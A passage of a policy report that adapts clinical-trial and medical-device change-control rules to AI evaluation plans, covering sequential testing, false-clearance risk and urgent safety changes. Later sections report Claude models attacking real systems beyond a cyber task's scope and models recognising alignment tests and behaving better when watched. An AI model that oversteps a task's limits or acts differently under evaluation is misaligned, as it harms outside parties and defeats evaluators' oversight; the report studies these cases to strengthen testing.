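E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. The FDA had published ICH's text for comment in September 2025, marked "not for implementation". The text the ICH Assembly adopted in June 2026 was an annex on good clinical practice, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's notice *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The Assembly's next meeting was due in mid-November. In its summary of ICH's 19 November announcement, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* mentions only a guideline on how long medicines keep, so E20 is probably still a draft. Until ICH adopts a final version, existing regional guidance, including the FDA's, remains valid.

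#### Should only adaptive designs need a justification?

ICH wants a "clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design, including a comparison with alternatives such as a fixed design. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the EMA received 22 comments on the draft guideline and that drug companies objected to this requirement in particular. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) wrote that "sponsors should not be constantly challenged to justify adaptive designs". A group of industry statisticians complained that even a standard group sequential design or a simple futility analysis would need more documentation than a fixed trial.

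EFPIA argues in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026) that fixed designs have risks too. A trial with no interim look may continue for years before the sponsor learns that it should have stopped, while patients keep receiving a worse treatment. EFPIA suggests that sponsors should often have to justify a fixed design as well. It also criticises the freedom to depart from an adaptation rule, because the statistical methods that permit this may be so conservative that the adaptive design loses its advantage.

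The objection is strong where a fixed design harms patients. It is weaker for an automated AI test, where running all 200 tasks harms nobody and may take only a few hours. A developer that wants early looks at such a test should explain what it gains from them. Early looks are easier to justify when a single long task costs hundreds of dollars, or when novices spend weeks in a laboratory study. A developer that fixes the number of tasks should also explain why it chose that number, since a small fixed test can be less reliable than a well-designed sequential one.

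### Sequential testing of language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI models, mostly to save computation. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results for 206 models that process both images and text, adding examples in batches of 100 and stopping when a chosen condition was met. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the data.

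In another comparison, of 1,000 pairs of strong models, a fixed sample of 1,200 examples was enough to tell 55% of the pairs apart with 95% confidence, while the sequential method told 76% apart. The sequential method could use more examples for close pairs, so this result compares it with a common shortcut, the fixed sample, rather than with a full test. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart usually needed the whole dataset.

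One of their stopping rules closely resembles a clearance decision because it ends the test once the score is confidently above or below a preset value. In one experiment, they dropped models that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full computation, compared with 50% without the preset value. If they wrongly judged a model to be below the preset value, they would lose a good product. In a safety evaluation where a low score clears a model, the same mistake would be a false clearance.

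Arviv and colleagues assume that examples are independent and that the number of looks is fixed in advance. They also note that stopping points can vary between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce. For a clearance decision, this is another reason to record the random order of the tasks.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool released by the UK AI Security Institute that ends testing when the estimate is precise enough, whether the score is good or bad. It measures precision by the width of a credible interval, the range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the data and the model's assumptions. Pilditch ran about 200 test items ten times each in nine settings and calculated where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened and full runs differed by 0.6 percentage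 points on average and 2.2 at most.

Stopping for precision removes the most obvious temptation, which is to stop when the score looks good. However, the results can still affect when the evaluation stops. Intervals for success rates are narrower near 0% and 100%, so an unlucky run of failures lowers the estimate and also brings the stop closer. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop, which gives rare successes more time to appear. None of the nine main settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. Optstop also does not limit the chance of false clearance to a stated level, so the parties would have to work out that chance by simulation before using Optstop in a plan.

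#### Methods that allow any number of looks

Other researchers use anytime-valid methods, which keep the error below the agreed level however often the evaluators look and whenever they stop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only at a sample size fixed in advance. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) instead construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated during the test, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true score. They use older models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than their selection rules, and a random order is also easier to audit.

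Many of these methods use e-values, which measure evidence like winnings in a fair game. For the 200-task suite, the evaluators could start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.4 each time the model fails a task and by 0.6 each time it solves one. A model exactly at the threshold is equally likely to fail or succeed, so the average multiplier is 1. For a stronger model, the average is below 1. Ville's inequality implies that the score of a model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluators can therefore clear the model as soon as its score reaches 20, without a schedule of looks.

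*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, applies a rule of this type and notes that it remains valid even if testers stop because the budget ran out. Results from the same episode are not independent, which makes them unsuitable for the rule, so the paper scores whole episodes instead.

The e-value rule above lets evaluators stop at any time, but it makes a model harder to clear late in the evaluation. After 50 tasks, it clears a model that has solved 16 or fewer, which is more lenient than the table's limit of 11. After 200 tasks, it is stricter, with a limit of 75 instead of 87. The multipliers suit a model that can solve 30% of the tasks, which would reach a score of 20 after about 40 tasks on average. If the model can solve 40%, the score has almost no tendency to grow, and the evaluators may run the whole suite without clearing the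 model.

The same rule would clear a model that failed the first nine tasks, because 1.4 to the ninth power is 20.7. The error calculation is correct, but nine tasks cannot cover the ways a model might help an attacker. ICH's requirement for a minimum amount of information before an early stop applies here too. The parties could, for example, allow no clearance before 100 tasks, which can only lower the chance of false clearance.

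Anytime-valid methods may be more useful for open-ended testing, in which evaluators follow up whatever looks suspicious. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a framework in which auditors do not have to specify beforehand which groups of cases they will examine or how they will sample them. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how drug trial researchers are beginning to consider e-values, but group sequential designs are the established method in that field. For a clearance decision on a fixed suite, the group sequential plan is easier to explain and check, and four looks are probably enough.

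### Training checkpoints are different models

All of these methods assume that every batch measures the same thing. In a drug trial, the thousandth patient receives the same drug as the first. In the 200-task example, the model, harness and settings stay the same from the first batch to the last. Developers also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a different model with its own success rate, so tests of four checkpoints are not four interim looks at one model.

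Suppose a developer runs 50 tasks on each of four checkpoints, whose true success rates are 20%, 30%, 40% and 55%. The expected total is 72.5 successes in 200 tasks, well below the cut-off of 87. The developer would probably clear the model, although the final checkpoint, which it intends to release, is above the threshold. Adding more checkpoints from early in training would make the model look even safer. No spending function can correct this, because the error comes from combining results across checkpoints, not from the number of looks.

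The evidence for clearance therefore has to come from the model the developer will release. Earlier checkpoints can still show how fast an ability is growing and when a full test is due. If a checkpoint is above the threshold, the finished model probably will be too, although later training can change what a model can or will do.

Testing successive checkpoints separately is another kind of repeated look. Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints that are all at the threshold, using the four-batch plan each time, and may release any that passes. If the results are independent, the chance of falsely clearing at least one can reach 21%. It would be lower if similar checkpoints tended to fail the same tasks. To keep the total at 5%, the parties could allow each test a 1% chance of false clearance. A simpler solution is for the developer to name the release candidate before the clearance test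 begins and to track progress during training with a different set of tasks.

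## Getting future changes approved in advance

An error budget lets the parties stop a test early or reschedule a look, but not replace the harness or the tasks. For those changes, they could adapt the predetermined change control plan from medical device regulation.

### The legal basis

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change to a device must normally submit a new application to the FDA, which is a heavy burden if it retrains the device's software every few months. The FDA proposed change control plans for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress wrote them into law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. According to FDA slides, the section covers every type of device.

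The FDA reissued its current advice for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter. The plan has the same three parts as in the December 2024 version, which explains the procedure in detail.

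### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that the list include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states whether software or people will make the change, whether every device will get it or only those at certain hospitals, and how often it expects to issue updates.

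For each change, the *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, keep the test data separate, retrain the model, evaluate its performance, and release the update. The evaluation method includes acceptance criteria, which are the results a change must achieve. The FDA suggests a table linking every change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test. It also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because comparing only with the previous version could miss a series of small losses that add up to a large one.

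In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control those risks. The manufacturer also considers how the changes affect one another and what would happen if it made all of them.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA considers three types of change potentially suitable for advance approval: improvements in measured performance, such as from retraining on new data; new inputs, such as scans from another make of machine; and some changes in use, such as tuning the device for a subgroup of its existing patients. The device must keep its intended use, and the changes should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness.

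In a hypothetical example from the FDA guidance, a manufacturer of software that analyses skin lesions has a plan for extending it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two new phones once tests show equivalent performance, but it can't switch to a thermographic camera or offer the software directly to patients, because the plan covers neither change.

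An unexpected improvement can also fall outside a plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when intensive care patients become unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can promote this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

### Failed tests and departures from the plan

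If a change fails its acceptance test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This rule is meant to stop manufacturers from repeating a test until they pass by luck, but it relies on the manufacturer's own investigation of the cause.

A manufacturer can also depart from its plan while making a listed change. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the measure of what counts as a correct answer), so it needs a new application. Departing from a plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

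Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a version with tracked changes, and it focuses its review on the new parts.

### A worked example: Fibresolve

In November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve, software from the Californian company Imvaria. Fibresolve analyses CT scans of the lungs to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, before they turn to invasive tests. The plan lists three changes:

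- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs besides the scan, potentially age, sex and lung function.

The main risk for all three is that the software might perform worse or work less well on other patients. For each, Imvaria must compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards of the original authorisation. The public summary requires performance to be at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin, but does not state the margin.

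In July 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reported the numbers for version 2. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease that the software detects) | Specificity (share of patients without it that the software correctly rules out) |
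|---|---|---|
| Must exceed | 30% | 80% |
| Must not fall by more than | 10 points | 10 points |
| Version 1 | 41.0% | 86.6% |
| Version 2 | 44.6% | 88.0% |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It detected three more patients with the disease and wrongly flagged three fewer without it. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero, so the study is good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but not that it helped.

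The 10-point margin is generous for software that detects 41% of cases. Three updates that each lost four points could each pass if compared only with the previous version, but together they would reduce sensitivity to 29%. The fixed minimum of 30% guards against this, as does the FDA's comparison with the original version.

Imvaria had already used these 300 patients to get its original authorisation. Using them again makes the comparison more precise, because both versions are tested on the same cases. But a company that knows how its first version did on a set of patients may design the next version with those results in mind, even if it never trains on their scans. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

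Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the protocol specified the margin in advance. They date the plan to the device's original authorisation, but the FDA record shows that the agency cleared it in November 2025. The date matters because a margin offers little protection if a company chooses it after seeing the results.

### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University School of Medicine found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and conclude that unidentified barriers remain.

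They also checked what information was available about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a method of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. These figures don't show how many manufacturers published their pass criteria. Fibresolve's summary describes the testing method but omits the margin. The FDA recommends that public documents include performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

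A developer and a testing institute would have less reason for secrecy. They need to keep the tasks private, but they can usually publish the pass criterion for a new harness without helping an attacker.

### Similar procedures in drug manufacturing and EU law

ICH's Q12 guideline, adopted in 2019, gives drug manufacturers a similar option called a *post-approval change management protocol*. Suppose a company expects to move production to another factory. It first submits a protocol that describes the move, the studies it will run and the criteria the results must meet. After the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the studies. If the results meet the criteria, the company reports them through the procedure in the protocol, which can be lighter than the usual one. If they don't, it must follow the normal rules for such a change.

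Under the drug procedure, the manufacturer tells the regulator about each change and its results. A device manufacturer with an FDA plan instead records the change internally, and the agency may see only a summary in a later application. The drug procedure is the better model for AI evaluations because the developer has an interest in how the change turns out, and a testing institute can review a reference model's scores quickly.

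The EU AI Act is looser. Article 43(4) requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail this requires, and describes the FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow. Providers also assess many high-risk systems themselves, so no outsider approves the list. An AI evaluation plan that copied these rules would let the developer decide whether a vague entry such as "improved harness" covered the change it wanted.

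### Changing the test instead of the product

All three procedures were designed for changes to a product. The FDA's plans also keep the test fixed while the product changes. Version 2 of Fibresolve was tested on the same patients and against the same criteria as version 1, and the ventilator company could no longer rely on its plan once it changed the reference standard. In an AI evaluation, the model under test stays the same and the parties need advance approval for changes to the test. They therefore have to fix the reference model, the threshold and the accepted chance of false clearance instead.

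Margins that are acceptable for a device can be dangerous in a frontier AI evaluation. In the 200-task plan, a single test with the cut-off of 87 has a 3.8% chance of clearing a model at the threshold. If a new harness lowered that model's success rate by five percentage points, the chance would rise to 36%. A drop of ten points, the margin in Fibresolve's plan, would raise it to 86%.

The incentives also differ. The FDA does not consider a manufacturer to have departed from the plan if it never makes a listed change, and the old version of the device stays on the market with the performance the FDA approved. An AI developer with the same freedom could decline every improvement to the harness and keep a test that increasingly underestimates its models. An AI evaluation plan should therefore make a listed change compulsory once its trigger occurs and the change passes validation.

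### A draft plan for an AI evaluation

The following draft is for the 200-task plan. Its reference model is the most recent model the institute has fully assessed, which can solve about 40% of such tasks. The token budget limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the model can process and produce in each attempt.

| Change | Trigger | Validation method | Pass criterion |
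|---|---|---|---|
| New harness version | The developer or the institute adopts a newer version for its other evaluations | Run the reference model on all 200 tasks with the old and new versions | The reference model solves at least as many tasks with the new version |
| Larger token budget | At least 10 of the reference model's 200 attempts run out of tokens | Let those attempts continue to twice the limit | They solve at least one more task. Repeat until a doubling adds none |
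| Replacement task set | Solutions to at least 10 tasks become public | The institute draws 200 tasks at random from a sealed reserve, which it wrote with the originals, and runs the reference model on them | The reference model solves at least 70 |
| Scoring correction | Either party finds a fault in the set-up or marking of a task | Two people who have not seen the new model's scores separately apply one written criterion to all 200 tasks | They agree on every affected task, and the recalculated cut-off keeps the chance of false clearance at or below 5% |

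These conditions apply to all four entries:

- Apart from scoring corrections, changes apply only to models whose clearance test has not begun.
- The developer sends the validation results to the institute before a change takes effect.
- If a change fails, the parties record the failure and keep the old version. They repeat the validation only if the institute agrees that an outside cause, such as a server fault, was responsible.
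- Each new harness must also match the original one on the reference model, and the parties run the reference model once with all adopted changes together.
- A score from a test with an unapproved change does not count towards clearance.

Under the *harness* criterion, the reference model's score must not fall. If the old and new harnesses give different results on about one task in ten, a new version that is really five points weaker has less than a 2% chance of passing. An equally good version fails almost half the time, but this does little harm because the evaluators can keep using the old one. The parties still need to check that the new harness suits newer models as well as the reference model.

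The *token budget* needs no allowance for chance, because longer attempts can add successes but can't undo existing ones. The result is a minimum, since a newer model may make better use of extra tokens.

The *replacement task* criterion is a rough check. The new set passes about 94% of the time if its tasks are as hard as the old ones, about half the time if the reference model's true success rate on them is five points lower, and 7% of the time if it is ten points lower. Drawing the new tasks at random from a reserve written at the same time is therefore the more important safeguard. If the new set fails, evaluators can keep the old tasks without making false clearance more likely, because leaked solutions tend to raise a model's score.

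A *scoring correction* can do the most damage if the parties forget to lower the cut-off. Suppose they remove ten faulty tasks but still clear models that solve 87 or fewer. The chance of false clearance rises from 3.8% to about 14%. To keep it below 5% with the remaining 190 tasks, the cut-off can be no higher than 83.

### Can a list cover enough of the changes?

People can only list changes they foresee. In the first Tufts study of trial amendments, companies attributed about a fifth of amendments to new safety information, and nobody could have listed those amendments in advance with a test and a pass criterion. The FDA also prefers a plan to cover only a few specific changes, which narrows it further. This may be one reason so few manufacturers have a plan, although Dabek and colleagues did not establish the cause.

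However, the parties don't need to know every detail of a change in advance. Fibresolve's plan allows a new model architecture without naming one, because the acceptance test applies to whichever architecture the company chooses. The harness entry in the draft works the same way, since the parties can agree how to compare next year's harness with this year's without knowing which prompts or tools the new one will contain.

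Broad entries are easier to abuse. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model. A developer might call software that gives a model web access a "new harness version", although web access changes what the test measures. The parties should set limits for each entry, as the skin lesion company does with its minimum camera specification. For the harness, they could require that internet access and the categories of tools stay the same.

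Even a short list would save time. Substantial amendments to British trials take an average of 48 days to approve. At that rate, four routine changes made one after another would take 192 days, longer than the usual gap between models. Approving them in advance would give the institute more time for the changes that can't go on a list, such as a newly discovered hazard or a different threshold.

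## Sorting changes by the approval they need, and acting first on a new hazard

If a change is not on an approved list, the parties have to decide whether it matters enough to need an amendment. Clinical trial law has rules for that decision, and an exception for changes that can't wait.

### How trial law sorts changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) calls a change a *substantial modification* if it is likely to substantially affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability and robustness of the trial's data. A sponsor needs approval before making one. The application has to describe the change, the reasons for it and its consequences for participants and data.

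One country's regulator leads the review of a change to the trial's science. It has six days to check that the application is complete and 38 days to assess it. Each country then has five days to decide, for a total of 49 days. Questions to the sponsor can add 31 days, and the application lapses if the sponsor doesn't answer in time.

Under European Union law, if a national regulator misses the deadline for its decision, the lead regulator's conclusion on scientific matters stands. On matters that each country assesses for itself, such as consent forms and payments to participants, the sponsor may go ahead.

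Britain has used four categories since new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*, guidance from the UK medicines regulator, describes them as follows:

| Category | What it covers | What the sponsor must do | Time limit for a first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial modification | Changes likely to have a substantial effect on safety, rights or data | Get approval first | 35 days |
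| Route B substantial modification | Changes on a published list, if the sponsor knows of no significant new safety concern | Apply in the same way; MHRA approves automatically if the change qualifies | 14 days, or 35 if an ethics committee must review it |
| Modification of an important detail | Changes with no significant effect on safety or rights that the authorities still need to know about | Notify the authorities | None |
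| Minor modification | Smaller changes | Keep a record | None |

The time limits start after a completeness check of up to seven days. Route B began as a pilot, in which applications took seven days on average, according to MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications* (2026).

Under the US rules in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, whether a change needs an amendment depends on the phase of the trial. In Phase I, the earliest trials in people, a change needs one only if it significantly affects participants' safety. In later phases, a change also needs one if it significantly affects the trial's scope or scientific quality. The sponsor must send the change to the FDA and get approval from an ethics committee, but it doesn't have to wait for the FDA's approval. Adding or dropping a test that monitors side effects requires an amendment.

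### Borderline cases and wrong labels

The same change can fall into different categories in different places. Adding a hospital to a trial is a substantial modification in the EU. In Britain, the sponsor only has to notify the authorities if there are no new documents to review. In the United States, a new investigator can receive the drug as soon as they join, and the sponsor has 30 days to tell the FDA.

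Changes to a trial's main outcome are harder to classify. MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications in Modifying a Clinical Trial Approval* (2026) lists changes to the primary objective and new measurements for the primary endpoint, so both can get MHRA's automatic approval. But MHRA's general guidance reserves Route A for endpoint changes that significantly affect safety or scientific value. A sponsor that wants to measure its main outcome differently could therefore argue for either route. An AI evaluation plan should not copy the faster Route B for such a change, because the change could make a disappointing result look better.

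The sponsor makes the first classification of a change in Britain and, according to GMP News' *How to Classify Changes to Ongoing Clinical Trials*, in the EU as well. The European Commission publishes a table of examples to help sponsors, which the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a German medicines regulator, recommends on its page *Subsequent Modifications*.

If a sponsor wrongly claims Route B, MHRA tells the sponsor within 14 days and reviews the change under Route A. The original 35-day limit still applies, so the sponsor loses little by trying. If an application contains several changes, all of them must qualify for Route B. If a sponsor submits a Route B change as Route A, MHRA may reject the application as invalid and ask for a new one.

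These checks catch only changes that a sponsor submits. If a sponsor wrongly treats a substantial change as minor, it submits nothing, and the regulator may not find out until it asks for the records. This is the most serious kind of mislabelling, and an AI developer in a hurry to release a model would have a clear reason to do it.

### Acting before approval

Some changes can't wait for a review. If an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk, European Union law requires the sponsor and investigator to take *urgent safety measures* to protect participants. The sponsor must tell the regulators about the event and the measures without undue delay, and within seven days of taking them.

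The sponsor then applies for approval of the change as a substantial modification. According to *Urgent safety measures*, a page from the Dutch regulator CCMO, the sponsor still acts and notifies regulators at once if they are already reviewing another modification, but it files the new application only after that review ends or after withdrawing the earlier one. The European Commission has proposed letting sponsors file separate modifications in parallel (Council of the EU, *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act*, 2026). Member states were still discussing the wider package in July 2026.

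The US exception is similar. A sponsor may immediately make a change to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants, provided it then notifies the FDA through an amendment. The rule sets no deadline for the notification.

On 22 May 2020, a paper in *The Lancet* reported more deaths among Covid-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, which the World Health Organization (WHO) was testing in its Solidarity trial of Covid-19 treatments. Three days later, WHO announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm. The trial's monitoring committee checked the deaths recorded so far and found no reason to change the protocol, and WHO resumed the arm on 3 June. The next day, three of the paper's authors retracted it because they could no longer vouch for the data. WHO dropped the drug from the trial two weeks later because it did not reduce deaths.

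A normal EU review of that pause could have lasted until mid-July. By acting first, WHO protected patients in case the paper was right. The paper turned out to be unreliable, but WHO lost only nine days because it could lift the pause.

Urgent safety measures are probably a small share of all changes, though there seem to be no published figures on how often sponsors take them. Safety information prompted only a minority of amendments in the first Tufts study, and very few of the changes with a stated reason in the British trials that Mott and colleagues reviewed.

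### A sorting test for evaluation plans

The EU definition protects participants and data. An AI evaluation plan needs to protect the clearance decision and the record of earlier results, so the parties can sort a change by asking two questions:

1. Could the change alter whether the model gets clearance?
2. Could it alter what a past result means?

If a change doesn't affect past results and couldn't alter clearance, the developer makes it and records it. If it affects only past results, the developer tells the institute and they correct or annotate those results while testing continues. If it could alter clearance, the institute has to approve it first, unless it is urgent.

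"Could" is rightly stricter than the EU's "likely". Suppose a shorter time limit reduces a threshold model's success rate in the 200-task plan from 50% to 48%. Few people would call that drop substantial, but it raises the chance of false clearance in a single test from 3.8% to about 11%.

| Change | Could it alter clearance? | Could it alter past results? | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|---|
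| Correct a spelling mistake in the plan's introduction | No | No | Record it |
| Postpone the test by two weeks, with the same saved copy of the model | No | No | Record it |
| Publish the average of ten attempts instead of the best, while the old score still decides clearance | No | Yes, because readers would compare different measures | Tell the institute and publish both scores for older models |
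| Rerun 15 tasks after a server failure | Yes, because the model gets a second chance | No | Approval first |
| Correct a spelling mistake in a task prompt | Yes, because the model may understand the task better | Yes, because older models got the old prompt | Approval first |
| Halve the time limit for each task | Yes | Yes | Approval first, after a run of the reference model |
| Cut off internet access after a model reaches real systems | Yes, because the model may solve fewer tasks | Yes | Act at once, then apply |
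| Add a test for a hazard first seen in training | Yes | Yes, because older models got clearance without it | Act at once, then apply |

The two spelling mistakes show why the parties can't sort changes by type alone. Typographical corrections are common in trial amendments, but exempting them all would also let a developer edit the prompts that the model sees.

The developer can classify each change first, as a trial sponsor does, because it knows most about the change. It should send the institute its whole log before the clearance decision, including the changes it considered minor. If the institute finds that one of these could have altered the result, scores produced after that change should not count until the institute has approved it. The institute's silence should never count as approval for such a change. Otherwise a developer could benefit from sending a request when the institute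 is busy.

### Hazards that appear while people are looking for something else

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

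A test of hacking ability counts solved tasks, so a model gets the same credit for a solution whether it stays inside the simulation or attacks strangers along the way. The runs revealed a hazard that the score could not measure, and people had to add new tests to understand it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that the institute's researchers added. They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, so that the model could repeat its behaviour without harming anyone, and asked it questions about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos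 5. A hazard first seen in one model can therefore be a reason to retest others that already have clearance.

The institute also stopped giving models internet access by default. That made the tests safer, but it may also have made clearance easier to get, because a model that can't look up documentation or download tools may solve fewer tasks. As with a weaker harness, even a small drop in performance can make false clearance much more likely. An urgent restriction on a test should still take effect at once, but the parties should not use the new scores for clearance until they have run the reference model under the same restriction.

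*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. During cyber evaluations built by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

The company wanted to disclose any incidents soon, so it first used a quick method to search about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training environments. An automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

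The quick search was worth doing because it let Anthropic tell the affected organisations early. It was also incomplete, so a finding that triggers an urgent change should always lead to a fuller check. A Claude model did the final review of other Claude models' behaviour, which remains a weakness.

Only the developer can see most of what happens during training, so the institute depends on it to report hazards that appear then. Some laws and company policies require such reports.

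### When a model recognises the test

A new ability can also undermine tests already in the plan. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it an opportunity to break a rule. If the model suspects a test, it may behave better than it would in normal use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

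A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic reports a measure closer to whether the model acts on it in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal states, and another model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it was judged to have done so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

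Without an estimate of how recognising the test affects a model's behaviour, the parties can't tell how likely they are to clear a model wrongly. Suppose a plan clears a model only if it breaks no rules in 300 runs, and the threshold is breaking them in 1% of real situations. A model at the threshold then has a 4.9% chance of false clearance. If it recognises the test in 43% of runs and always behaves well in those, the chance rises to 18%. If it does so in 96% of runs, the chance is 89%. The last two figures are worst cases, because recognition may not change what the model does, so the true chance could be close to 5% or close to 89%.

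Developers can add a test for this. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test and reran its evaluations. The system card reported that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Repeating this comparison for each new model would let the parties adjust the number of runs or the pass criterion.

The same score now supports a weaker conclusion, even though nobody has edited the plan. The parties should put such a finding through the sorting test as they would a change to the text, and the answer to both of the test's questions is yes.

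Recognition also lets people explain away a bad result. In the UK incident, a developer could argue that the nine runs should not count because the model thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure anyway. Excusing such runs would change the scoring rules, which a plan should not allow after anyone has seen the results.

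### An urgent rule and its costs

Trial regulators can also require changes themselves. In Britain, MHRA or an ethics committee can tell a sponsor to modify a trial for safety or scientific validity, normally with at least seven days' notice. An evaluation plan could give both parties a faster power:

- If either party finds evidence of a severe hazard that the plan doesn't test for, or evidence that an existing test is misleading, it may add a test or restrict the model's use at once.
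- It must send the other party its evidence within seven days and then apply for an amendment.
- The institute sets the cut-off score for an added test before anyone runs it on the new model.
- Nobody can later remove a test or restriction added under this rule.
- Nobody can use the rule to drop a test, raise a cut-off score or lift a restriction.

Adding a test before approval is fairly safe here because, if a model has to pass every test, an extra one can't increase the chance of wrongly clearing it. The ban on removing tests keeps a developer from adding one to look responsible, then dropping it when the model fails. Whether such one-way rules are justified in general also depends on how they work over many revisions.

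The main drawback is that safe models will fail more often. In the 200-task plan, a model that can solve 40% of the tasks is well below the threshold, but it has a 14% chance of failing a single test with the cut-off of 87. Urgent additions might bring three equally strict tests for other hazards, with the model equally far below the threshold on each. If the results are independent, its chance of failing at least one of the four tests is then 45%.

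The added tests also take time and money, even once they are too easy to be useful. A software test costs little to keep, but a laboratory study with novices could delay every later model by weeks.

False alarms are a greater problem. WHO was able to resume its hydroxychloroquine arm after nine days. A rule against removing a restriction would have forced it to abandon the arm because of a paper that was later retracted. People may also hesitate to impose a permanent restriction while the evidence is still early, which is when an urgent rule is most useful.

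The parties can reduce these drawbacks by limiting the rule to the model in which the hazard appeared. The tests and restrictions would then last as long as that model is in use, and the parties would decide what to keep when they agreed the next model's plan. The developer still couldn't remove a test to get the current model cleared, and one false alarm wouldn't add tests and restrictions to every later model. Even this may be too rigid for restrictions on use, because keeping one protects nobody if a fuller investigation shows that the original evidence was wrong.

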